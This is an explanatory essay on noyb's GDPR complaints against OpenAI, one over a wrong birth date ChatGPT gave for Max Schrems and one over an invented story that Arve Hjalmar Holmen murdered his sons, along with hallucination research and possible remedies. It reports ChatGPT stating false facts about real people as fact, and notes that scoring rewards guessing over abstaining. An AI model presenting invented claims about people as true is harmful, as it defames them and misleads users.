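# noyb's complaints against OpenAI over false personal information from ChatGPT

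## The accuracy rules and how a chatbot gets personal facts wrong

In April 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria against OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, because ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for a public figure and OpenAI said it could not correct the error. In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, over a ChatGPT answer that falsely said a man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered two of his sons. In its announcements of both complaints, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) and *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accuses OpenAI of breaching the duty to keep personal data accurate under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The GDPR also applies in Norway through the European Economic Area agreement.

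The Austrian lawyer and privacy advocate Max Schrems started noyb, a donation-funded organisation in Vienna that works to enforce data protection law. According to its *About Us* page, noyb has more than 20 legal and IT experts and more than 5,000 supporting members, and it combines strategic litigation with press campaigns. Its announcements therefore give one party's side of a dispute and are written to persuade.

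noyb can act in these cases because of Article 80(1) GDPR. A person may mandate a non-profit body to lodge a complaint on his or her behalf, provided that the body has public-interest objectives in its statutes and is active in data protection. The mandate can also cover going to court against the regulator or the company. So each complaint belongs to one individual, even where noyb asks for changes that would reach everyone else.

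### What the GDPR asks of a controller

The GDPR puts its duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whether or not it is true, so a made-up birthday attached to a real name counts. If only true information counted, the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected would never apply.

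Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". The definitions in Article 4 do not include "accurate", but the ordinary meaning is enough for a date of birth, which is either right or wrong.

The same provision requires the controller to take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. The word "reasonable" limits the effort that the law can demand. But because the duty covers "every" such step, on a natural reading a controller that tried one remedy and stopped would have to explain why it did not try the others.

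Whether personal data is inaccurate must also be judged "having regard to the purposes" of the processing. An address from 2010 is fine in an archive of letters from that year but wrong in a delivery list. For a chatbot, the judgment depends largely on how its purpose is described. A wrong birthday matters little if ChatGPT is meant to produce fluent text, but it defeats the purpose if ChatGPT is meant to answer users' questions, including questions about people. noyb takes the second view and argues that errors people might tolerate in homework help are unacceptable in information about individuals.

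Both qualifiers, reasonableness and purpose, appear only in the words about erasing and rectifying. Read literally, the opening requirement of accuracy is unconditional, and noyb's lawyer Joakim Söderberg reads it that way when he says in noyb's announcement that "Personal data has to be accurate." The other reading takes the provision as a whole and holds that the law would require reasonable precautions and prompt correction, since no controller can guarantee that every item it handles is true. The wording alone does not settle which reading is right, and the choice matters a great deal for chatbots because they produce some false statements however carefully their makers work.

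Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying and for being able to demonstrate compliance. In practice, OpenAI has to show what steps it took and why it considered others unreasonable. A complainant who can see only the chatbot's answers does not have to prove what went wrong inside the system.

These duties bind a controller all the time, whether or not anyone has complained. Alongside them the GDPR gives people rights that they have to invoke:

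- Article 15 is the right of access. A person can obtain a copy of the data that a controller processes about them, the recipients or categories of recipient, and any available information about the source.
- Article 16 is the right to rectification of inaccurate data, "without undue delay".
- Article 17 is the right to erasure, which depends on one of several listed grounds. Inaccuracy is not on the list. Someone who wants a false statement erased needs another ground, most obviously that the controller processed the data unlawfully.

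Article 12(3) gives the controller one month to report what it has done about such a request. The controller can take two more months if the complexity or number of requests makes this necessary, but it must announce the extension within the first month. If it refuses the request, it must also give its reasons within a month and tell the person that they can complain.

Whether a controller corrects data on request or on its own initiative can also matter to other people. Article 19 requires a controller that rectifies data on request to notify everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. According to the legal commentary *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)*, Article 19 does not cover corrections made on the controller's own initiative, but the principles of accuracy and fairness still require reasonable efforts to inform recipients when the corrected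 item matters to the person it concerns. With a chatbot, the recipients would include users who had already read the false answer.

National data protection regulators, which the GDPR calls supervisory authorities, enforce these rules. Article 58 lets an authority demand information, carry out audits and get access to the data and equipment. It can then issue a reprimand, order the company to grant a person's request, order it to change its processing in a specified way by a specified date, or restrict or ban the processing. Under Article 83(5), a breach of the accuracy principle or of the rights just listed carries a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In both cases, the authority that would use these powers is now Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), under the GDPR's one-stop-shop for cross-border processing, according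 to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* and its file on the Norwegian case.

### How a language model arrives at a birthday

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that generates text one word or part of a word at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece. The software picks a piece, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

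The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next in a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that these texts carry no labels marking statements as true or false.

When a sentence starts with a person's name and the words "was born on", a language model puts nearly all its probability on dates, because a date nearly always comes next in its training text. That text contains Albert Einstein's birth date many times, so the correct date stands out as the most probable. It may not contain an obscure person's birth date at all. The model then spreads its probability across the calendar but still outputs a date, and the sentence looks exactly like the one about Einstein. A false statement that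 a language model generates as if it were fact is called a hallucination.

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

noyb blames such errors on the fact that chatbots merely predict the next likely word. Kalai and colleagues think this misses the cause, since a human speaker also produces one word at a time. Their argument applies to any system that someone fits closely to a body of text. To generate only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell true ones from false ones, and they prove that its rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on that sorting task. Spelling follows patterns,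 so a model can learn to sort good spelling from bad. Birthdays follow none. For each person there is one correct date and 364 plausible wrong ones, and nothing about the name helps to choose.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, first linked the expected error rate to facts that appear only once in the training data. The 2025 paper extends the result to questions and to answers of "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. When many items in a sample have appeared only once, many others must exist that have not appeared yet, and the share of one-time items estimates the chance that the next item will be new. The 20% therefore mostly represents people whose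 birthdays were not in the training data, which a model could still get wrong even if it had memorised every date in that data.

The full bound for birthdays, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by *N*, and *δ* measures miscalibration, roughly how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. With *s* at 0.20, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point, leaving 19.5%. With 100 million training examples, the third term subtracts another 1.5 points, leaving 18% minus *δ*. The guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7% with one million examples, and with ten thousand the formula gives no minimum above zero. Kalai and colleagues also show that a perfectly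 calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in the 100-million case, so the true minimum in that case is between 18% and 20%.

"A fifth of the birthdays" means a fifth of the training examples, many of which are about famous people. Suppose 1,000 birthday statements cover 200 people once each and 40 celebrities twenty times each. The seen-once rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, although those 200 people make up 83% of everyone mentioned. The error rate is weighted similarly, because it counts each question as often as it comes up. An unknown person who asks about himself has a much higher than 20% chance of getting a wrong answer. If the training text lacks his birthday and the model names a date anyway, the date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

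The result assumes that every training statement is true, that every birthday is random and has only one written form, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text does. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these assumptions fail. The result also assumes that the model is calibrated, which is the assumption a developer can do something about. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) summarises the bound as the seen-once rate minus miscalibration. A model that always answers "I don't know" escapes the bound entirely because it matches the training text very badly. OpenAI trains its models further after pretraining, so the 20% is not an estimate of ChatGPT's error rate. The birthday theorem also doesn't cover a whole invented life story. Kalai and colleagues can fit a biography into their general framework by counting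 it as an error if it contains any falsehood, but that treats a wrong birthday and a false claim of murder as equally serious.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that in the original framework of Kalai and Vempala, a "fact" is anything in the body of text, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. A model that repeated a false claim from its training text would not be hallucinating by this definition, but the claim would still be inaccurate under Article 5(1)(d).

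Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but OpenAI says this only partly works, because the way developers score their models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A randomly guessed birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose subtracting points for wrong answers. With a penalty of nine points, the same guess would lose almost nine points on average.

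In figures OpenAI published for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older o4-mini model declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, while its share of right answers was only slightly lower, at 22% compared with 24%. OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and a theory that blames tests used across the whole field is convenient for the company. But noyb could also use the conclusion to argue that if a model can decline to state a birthday, training it to do so could count as a "reasonable step".

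### Why there is no single entry to correct

When a bank has the wrong date of birth for a customer, by contrast, a clerk can find the record by account number and overwrite the date, and every later lookup returns the new one. The right to rectification in Article 16 easily fits this case.

A language model has no such record. Its parameters jointly produce every answer, and it generates the date as it answers. The three answers about Kalai's birthday disagreed with one another, which is hard to explain if the model had stored one wrong date that could be corrected. Some errors do start from a false sentence in the training text, which the developer can remove. But removing it does not change a model that has already learned from it until the developer trains that model again.

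OpenAI says such a sentence is also difficult to find. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns a separate complaint, from a person who had asked OpenAI for a copy of all personal data used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data are unstructured, are not linked to particular identities and have no index like a search engine's. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had found no trace of this person's, but that such a search would miss other passages about the same person. OpenAI promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The DPC closed the file after the complainant stopped responding, and its record contains no finding on whether OpenAI's technical explanation was correct.

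The remaining measures, such as further training or a filter on the output, change the answers. A filter can block more than the false detail. When OpenAI refused to correct the Austrian complainant's date of birth, it said that blocking the date would mean blocking all information about him.

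## The Austrian complaint: a wrong date of birth that OpenAI would not correct

The Austrian complainant is a public figure whose date of birth is not on the internet. When asked for it, ChatGPT gave several different dates, all of them wrong. noyb blacked out his name in the complaint, but Meyer (2024) reports in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’* that noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed he is the complainant. It looks like a test case, since noyb's announcement mentions no harm to him from the wrong dates, and a birthday suits a test because nobody can argue about whether it is right. The Polish security researcher Lukasz Olejnik had already filed a complaint about OpenAI in Poland in 2023.

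On 4 December 2023 Schrems asked OpenAI for access to his data and for erasure of the wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied on 7 February 2024 and refused to remove the date of birth. The normal one-month deadline had ended on 4 January, so the reply was late unless OpenAI had announced an extension by then. According to datenschutz notizen's *A closer look at noyb's complaint against OpenAI*, OpenAI answered the access request with account information only, leaving out anything from its chat databases or training data.

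noyb formally pleads less than its announcement might suggest. It alleges breaches of the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) and of Articles 12(3) and 15, on access. It does not plead Article 16 or Article 17, the individual rights to rectification and erasure. Whatever noyb's reason, the choice has a practical use. Article 17(3)(a) rules out erasure where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, and Article 5(1)(d) contains no such exception.

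noyb asked the Austrian supervisory authority, the DSB, to investigate how OpenAI ensures the accuracy of personal data in its language models. It also wants the authority to order OpenAI to answer the access request and bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and to impose a fine. An order to fix this one date is not on the list.

### Technical impossibility as a defence

According to noyb, OpenAI had a filter that could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing Schrems's name, but it could not block his date of birth without blocking everything else about him. OpenAI argued that blocking everything would violate its own freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed about a public figure. It added that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research". OpenAI did not comment to Meyer before publication, so these reasons come from noyb's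 account.

noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf replied that "The technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around." In her view, a company may not use a system to generate data about people if the system cannot produce accurate results. OpenAI's explanation would then amount to an admission that its processing is unlawful.

The word "reasonable" allows for technical limits, but OpenAI would have to show that it could not reasonably have built a better filter. It described only the filter it had built by early 2024.

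The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which Europe's supervisory authorities coordinate, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023. In its report of May 2024, the taskforce rejected technical impossibility as a justification for breaching the GDPR, because controllers must take data protection into account when they choose how a system will work. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) quotes the taskforce's finding that OpenAI's transparency measures were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

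The taskforce also noted that OpenAI steers people toward erasure when ChatGPT's complexity makes rectification unfeasible. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* takes this to mean that people cannot get a false statement corrected but can stop ChatGPT from generating it again. Schrems got neither a correction nor an end to the false statements. The taskforce's conclusions were preliminary and do not bind the Irish regulator that now has the complaint.

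The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of the GDPR bind national authorities, has rejected a similar excuse. Its *Deldits* judgment concerned a refugee in Hungary whose gender identity was male but whom the asylum authority had registered as female. The authority refused to change the entry without proof of surgery, and Hungarian law had no procedure for recognising a transgender identity. According to the CJEU's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), a state cannot rely on such a gap in its own law to limit the right to rectification. noyb could argue that a company should not be able to rely on a gap in its own software either. The analogy is limited, because a Hungarian official could easily have changed the register entry if the rules had allowed it, whereas OpenAI says that it has no entry to change.

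A German case from 2013 is technically closer. The Federal Court of Justice considered Google's autocomplete function, which had suggested damaging words after a person's name because of patterns in other users' searches. As datenschutz notizen recounts, the court held Google liable because Google controls how the suggestions are produced. Google did not have to filter suggestions in advance, but it did have to correct errors it knew about. The court applied German personality rights, not the GDPR. Still, under the autocomplete ruling a duty to act begins once the company knows of an error, and Schrems had told OpenAI about this one.

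None of this establishes de Graaf's conclusion. If no reasonable step would have removed the date, OpenAI did not breach its duty to take reasonable steps. noyb would need the stricter reading, that Article 5(1)(d) requires accuracy unconditionally. It is hard to see how any company could then lawfully offer a chatbot that talks about people, since all chatbots sometimes get facts about people wrong.

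Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University Grenoble Alpes, argues against that reading in a late-2024 article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He warns that demanding absolute accuracy, or fining companies for harmless errors such as a celebrity's wrong birth date, would lead to costly measures and make AI less useful in Europe. He wants authorities to consider a chatbot's purpose and risks, and to handle errors through requests about its output, much as they do with search engines. But he accepts that a company that refuses to remove a public figure from its answers must make every reasonable effort to remove the inaccurate part. Even under this more lenient approach, then, OpenAI's refusal is defensible only if the company could not reasonably have filtered out the birthday alone.

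### Free expression and false facts

noyb's answer to the free-expression argument is that false facts are not protected expression. The strongest support for this is the judgment of the CJEU (2022) in *TU and RE v Google*. Two managers of a group of investment companies had asked Google to remove links to critical articles from the results of searches for their names, because they said that the articles contained false claims. Google refused, arguing that it did not know whether the claims were true.

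The Court held that freedom of information can outweigh data protection, particularly for people in public life. But it does not when more than a minor part of the content is false, because the right to inform and be informed does not include a right to spread or receive false information. By that reasoning, there is no public interest in the wrong date of birth.

OpenAI can cite the same judgment, because the Court also considered it disproportionate to remove links to whole articles when only minor information in them is wrong. Blocking everything about Schrems because of a wrong date of birth looks like a good example of what the Court wanted to avoid. But whether the date is minor depends on what the user asked, since a detail in a long biography is the entire answer to someone who asked when Schrems was born.

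The Court expects a search engine to comply only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and OpenAI could try to argue that its technical problem puts correction beyond its "capabilities". But the Court used the phrase to spare Google from investigating disputed facts in other people's articles. If the person provides enough evidence that the information is manifestly wrong, the search engine has to act. An identity document would prove a date of birth, and OpenAI's reported reasons do not include any doubt that the dates were wrong. ChatGPT's sentence also has no separate publisher whom Schrems could pursue instead.

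One milder remedy in the judgment would suit a chatbot quite well. The CJEU's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022) explains that a search engine that knows of legal proceedings about the accuracy of some content must warn users about them. The equivalent for ChatGPT would be to add a note that Schrems disputes the date whenever it gives a birth date for him. This would not block any other information about him, but OpenAI would still need software to recognise when an answer contains the date.

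OpenAI could also argue that the date was not legally "inaccurate", because accuracy in law depends on the purpose of the data. The leading case is the CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), about a trainee accountant in Ireland who wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The Court decided that the script was his personal data but that he could not use the right to rectification to correct his wrong answers. An exam is meant to record what the candidate knew, and the errors are part of that record. The script would be inaccurate if, for example, someone had mixed up the papers and attributed another candidate's answers to him.

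By analogy, OpenAI could say that ChatGPT's output accurately records which words the model calculated as probable, mistakes included. That argument would work for a researcher testing the model, but not for a user who asks for Schrems's birthday and gets a date stated as fact. The mixed-up papers are a better comparison, since Schrems ended up with a birthday that is not his. *Deldits* also supports this comparison, because the Court reasoned that an entry meant to identify someone has to match who that person actually is.

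### Whether the model itself contains personal data

Nobody seriously disputes that the sentence giving Schrems a false date of birth is personal data, but authorities have disagreed about whether the model that produced it also contains personal data. If it does, a person's rights could extend to the model's parameters, and OpenAI might have to change the model rather than just filter its output.

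*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues that a language model does not store personal data. A model splits text into tokens, which are usually fragments of words, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". From training it retains numerical relationships between tokens, for instance that "ller" often follows "Mü". The Hamburg authority argues that these fragments and relationships do not point to any particular person, unlike a vehicle identification number or an exam script.

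It also answers the objection that researchers have extracted training data from such models. Under the CJEU's case law, a person counts as identifiable only if someone could identify them by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks take expertise and time, and the attacker needs the original training data to check whether an output is real.

This argument is weak for famous people. Anyone can get Donald Trump's birth date from a chatbot by asking for it, without an attack. Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, writes that a simple prompt beginning "Who is" can be enough. She considers it very likely or even certain that someone can identify some of the people in the training data of public general-purpose models. Her *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) also reports,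 based on accounts from two independent sources, that the Hamburg authority expressly gave up its view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), also states that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data.

The EDPB took a middle position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Varytimidou, in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, quotes its view that models trained with personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", so authorities have to examine each model. The EDPB secretariat (2025) explained in slides on the opinion that a model can be anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data through queries. ChatGPT's models would have trouble meeting the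 condition on queries. However, the opinion leaves authorities a lot of discretion. Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counted "case by case" 16 times and "may" or "might" 161 times in it, and expects authorities to reach different conclusions.

OpenAI cannot rely on the difficulty of correcting a language model to argue that the model contains no personal data. In *Nowak*, the Irish authority argued that exam scripts should not count as personal data because candidates would then have rights to access and rectify them. The CJEU replied that such consequences cannot affect the classification.

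Schrems can make his accuracy and access claims whichever side of this dispute is right. Even the Hamburg authority accepts that people can demand access, erasure and rectification for a chatbot's input and output, and that they have rights during training. Articles about a public figure like Schrems are very likely to be in the training data. If OpenAI can search that data for an email address, as it told the Irish regulator, it could presumably also search for a name as unusual as "Schrems".

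The refusal of access also makes the error harder to deal with. In *Nowak* the Court described access as necessary for people to check their data and have them corrected or erased. Without information about sources, Schrems cannot tell whether ChatGPT picked up a wrong date from a web page or guessed, and the remedy depends on which it was. ChatGPT gave several dates, which suggests that it guessed.

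### What a correction could consist of

noyb's announcement points to an outcome in which ChatGPT tells users that it does not have Schrems's date of birth. That makes more sense than the usual correction, which would replace the wrong date with the right one. The true date is not online, so Schrems would have to give it to OpenAI, and ChatGPT would then give it to anyone who asked.

An output filter is the most direct way to keep the false date out of ChatGPT's answers. As Christakis describes it, software recognises that a draft answer refers to a particular person, checks whether the company has approved a removal request for that person, and suppresses the answer if so. This is the all-or-nothing block that OpenAI offered as its only option. A narrower filter would have to remove only the date of birth, even when the model writes that Schrems "turned 30 last week" or answers in Finnish.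 If the filter is too broad, it also deletes the dates of his court cases. At the end of 2024 Christakis thought that filters "might become able in the future" to work this precisely. A filter also does not change the model, so another company's product built on the same model may still give the false dates.

With web lookup, the software searches the internet and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. This helps when reliable pages state the fact. No such page gives Schrems's birthday, so a search helps only if the empty result leads the model to answer "I don't know." If a page gives a wrong date, the search may supply that date.

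Developers can also train that behaviour into the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The examples would show the model declining to give birthdays it has no good basis for. This also protects people who never file a request. But as OpenAI's SimpleQA figures show, even a model that often declines still gives some wrong answers, so developers cannot guarantee to any one person that fine-tuning has removed the false date.

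Model editing is more targeted. Engineers try to find and change only the parameters that produce one association, such as a name with a date. The Hamburg authority doubts that anyone can do this without putting the whole model at risk. It cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic altered the part of a model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot's answers then centered on the bridge whatever the prompt. But Anthropic made that change strong on purpose, so the experiment is poor evidence of what a small edit would do. A more basic problem is that editing requires a specific association to overwrite, and ChatGPT has given several different birthdays for Schrems.

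In machine unlearning, developers modify a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Pesch disputes AI providers' claim that this is impossible and says it is usually just laborious. But removing some people's data can make it easier to extract the data of the people who remain, so Pesch thinks a filter may be the appropriate solution in individual cases. Unlearning suits cases where the model has memorised a false sentence. But if no training text contains the wrong birthday, there is nothing specific to remove, and OpenAI would have to make the model forget Schrems altogether. That would cause the problem OpenAI raised in its reply, the loss of all information about a public figure.

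Outsiders can hardly measure how well any of these methods would work in ChatGPT. Pesch concludes that regulators should require providers to produce research on which protective measures are feasible and effective, and should not accept bare assertions. For Schrems's complaint, OpenAI would have to show how often its attempts to filter out a birthday failed and how much else they blocked.

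## The Norwegian complaint: a man falsely described as a child murderer

Arve Hjalmar Holmen lives in Norway, holds no public office and has never faced a criminal charge. In August 2024 he asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The complaint that noyb (2025) filed for him on 20 March 2025 with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian supervisory authority, reproduces the answer in full. ChatGPT wrote that Holmen had become known through a tragedy in Trondheim in December 2020. It said that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home, and that a court had convicted him of murdering them and of trying to murder his third son. It also said that he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison and that the case had shocked the nation.

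ChatGPT invented the crimes, the trial and the sentence, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons. The two boys in the answer are three years apart, which noyb calls "eerily similar" to the real age difference. noyb blacked out the real figure, and Holmen told the BBC only that the gap was roughly right. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* lists the sons' ages among the correct details, but noyb does not claim that the ages are correct.

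Nobody outside OpenAI can say where the true details came from. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and found no murder case connected with Holmen's name. This counts against the usual explanation, a mix-up like the one in which Microsoft's Copilot presented the court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had only written about.

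Holmen's own prompts are another possible source. He made several searches that day, including one for his brother, and got a number of false stories. noyb admitted to the BBC that these searches could have influenced the answer. ChatGPT could have repeated anything Holmen had typed about his family earlier in the conversation as a fact about him. noyb has released only a screenshot of the final answer, not the earlier prompts. ChatGPT may also have named Trondheim by chance, since it is one of Norway's largest cities and a reasonable guess for someone with a Norwegian name.

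noyb says that the false answer also came up in other users' accounts but has published no evidence of this. The Decoder tried ChatGPT and four competing chatbots and could not reproduce it. That is weak evidence against noyb, because ChatGPT had changed by then. OpenAI's public statement does not dispute that ChatGPT gave the answer.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and, according to noyb, received a template reply that did not deal with his case. After noyb's complaint became public, OpenAI told the BBC that it was still reviewing the complaint, that the case concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that online search had since made the product more accurate. OpenAI also pointed to its privacy centre, where people can request corrections and deletions.

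### A graver error and a narrower claim

A false report of a murder conviction could damage Holmen's reputation in a way that a wrong birthday would not damage Max Schrems's. Holmen says he is most afraid that someone could read the answer and believe it. In the complaint, noyb says the story could harm him if it leaked in his community, but it names no one who had read it before he and noyb made it public.

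JD Harriman, a California lawyer interviewed in *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him* (Smith, 2025), pointed out that ChatGPT had not communicated the story to any third party, which would be a serious problem in an American defamation case. If Holmen forwarded it, he would himself be the publisher. The GDPR's accuracy principle, by contrast, applies to inaccurate data even if nobody else has seen them and nobody has suffered a loss. Harm matters later, when authorities deciding on a fine must consider the gravity of the breach and the damage it caused (Article 83(2)).

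OpenAI also can't rely on the main argument it used against Schrems, the public's right to be informed about a public figure, because Holmen is a private person. Even a filter that stopped ChatGPT from answering any question about him would barely affect other users.

noyb alleges a single breach, of Article 5(1)(d). It makes no access claim, although its announcement accuses OpenAI of ignoring the right of access. This keeps the case focused, since no authority can dispose of it by ordering OpenAI to send an overdue reply. But it also means that Holmen is not using the complaint to demand information about sources, which might explain how ChatGPT came to mention Trondheim and three sons. He depends on the authority, now the Irish DPC, to ask.

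In the complaint noyb asks for:

- an order that OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen
- a temporary restriction on processing Holmen's data while the investigation is going on
- a fine, which noyb puts forward as a suggestion

The heading above the second request also mentions notifying everyone who received the output, but the request itself leaves this out.

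noyb seeks a remedy for one man here, whereas in the Austrian case it did not ask for an order to correct the one wrong date. Its announcement suggests that the fine-tuning would address inaccurate results in general, but the complaint limits it to results about Holmen. How the temporary restriction would work is less clear, because the model contains no file on Holmen that OpenAI could lock. In practice, it would probably mean a filter on his name.

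### What is left to correct

noyb concedes in the complaint that OpenAI has since released a model that searches the web and may be less likely to repeat the story. In its announcement it goes further and says that ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. OpenAI can therefore reply that it has already done most of what noyb wants. Whether that is enough depends on where the false story could still be.

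The clearest case is the original conversation, which noyb says still exists and to which it gives a permanent link. This is ordinary stored text, so OpenAI can find and delete it without changing the model. OpenAI might object that a chat log is accurate as a record of what ChatGPT wrote, much as the CJEU treated wrong exam answers in *Nowak*. That argument is stronger for a log than for a live answer, but anyone who opened the link without knowing the background would still read that Holmen killed his children.

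The story could also be in OpenAI's training data. noyb says that OpenAI trains on users' ChatGPT conversations by default, and that Holmen could be sure the story was gone only if OpenAI retrained the whole model. noyb has no evidence that OpenAI trained on this conversation. If it did, later models would have been trained on ChatGPT's false guess. The complaint has also led many news articles to repeat the story. They say that it is false, and ChatGPT should say so too if it finds them in a web search, but they also connect Holmen's name with child murder far more often than any text did before.

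According to noyb, the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as much as data it shows to users, so hiding a false statement is not enough. However, it is disputed whether a model contains personal data at all. If ChatGPT made the story up on the spot, the model may never have contained a claim that Holmen was a murderer, only a tendency to invent a biography for someone it had little information about. Web search makes such inventions less likely to appear, but only when ChatGPT runs a search and finds something useful.

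Google recently raised a very similar defence in a Munich regional court. Its AI-generated search overviews had linked two publishing companies to fraud and subscription traps, partly by confusing them with unrelated firms. Google argued that machine learning had since revised the text and that there was no longer any risk of repetition. In May 2026 the court still ordered Google to stop making most of the statements, because Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the statements again (LG München I, 2026).

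The GDPR does not protect companies, so the court applied German personality rights, and its ruling does not bind the Irish authority. But its point about unpredictable output applies at least as well to ChatGPT. If the August 2024 answer breached the GDPR, an authority can still issue a reprimand or a fine for it, even if ChatGPT has since improved and the authority finds nothing left to correct.

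### Whether an invented story is personal data

The accuracy principle applies only if the murder story is personal data about Holmen. In *Nowak*, the CJEU broadly interpreted the words "any information" in the GDPR's definition of personal data. They include opinions and assessments as well as facts, and information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person.

The murder story easily meets this standard. It is about Holmen, ChatGPT gave it in answer to a question about who he is, and people in Trondheim who believed it would treat him differently. It also includes his full name, the right city and the right number of sons, which leave little doubt about which man it describes. On this broad reading, it makes no difference that ChatGPT invented the information.

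In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Per Meyerdierks, a partner at the law firm GSK Stockmann, and Marek Steffen Jansen, Volkswagen's privacy strategist, argue that many privacy lawyers move too quickly to the accuracy principle. They think the harder question is whether every hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. They do accept that ChatGPT's answer identified Holmen, because it combined his full name with details resembling his real life.

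Holmen would probably win on this test too. He asked a factual question, and nothing in the answer suggested fiction. It gave a date, a place, two ages and a prison sentence in the tone of a news summary.

The choice between the two readings matters more when a user asks for fiction. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a crime story in which a named neighbour kills his sons. On the broad reading, the story is personal data about the neighbour, who could ask for a copy and perhaps for erasure. He would have trouble calling it inaccurate, because accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing, which here was to write fiction. On the narrow reading, only statements that appear factual count as personal data, so the GDPR does not cover the story and the neighbour has to rely on defamation law or something similar.

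The broad reading therefore allows for the difference between fact and fiction without taking away the neighbour's other rights. A sensible objection is that a model inventing a character may happen to use a real person's name. But a name alone often does not identify anyone, so the requirement that a person be identifiable excludes many of these accidents.

A test based on appearance would also give OpenAI's warnings much more legal effect. If an on-screen notice could make a factual-looking answer count as fiction, OpenAI could use one to exempt everything ChatGPT writes about people from the GDPR.

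### Whether a warning is enough

That line currently reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." OpenAI also says that output may not always be accurate and may misrepresent real people. noyb treats this as an admission that OpenAI's model cannot comply with the accuracy principle. That follows only if the principle is read strictly, so that every error is a breach.

noyb's other objection is better. Its lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli says that a disclaimer "does not make the law go away", and the wording of Article 5(1)(d) supports her. The steps it requires are steps to erase or rectify inaccurate data, and a general warning does neither. ChatGPT shows the same warning with true and false answers, so it doesn't help a reader tell them apart. A neighbour who wanted to check the story about Holmen would have to search newspaper archives for a trial that never happened, and might still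 wonder whether he had missed it.

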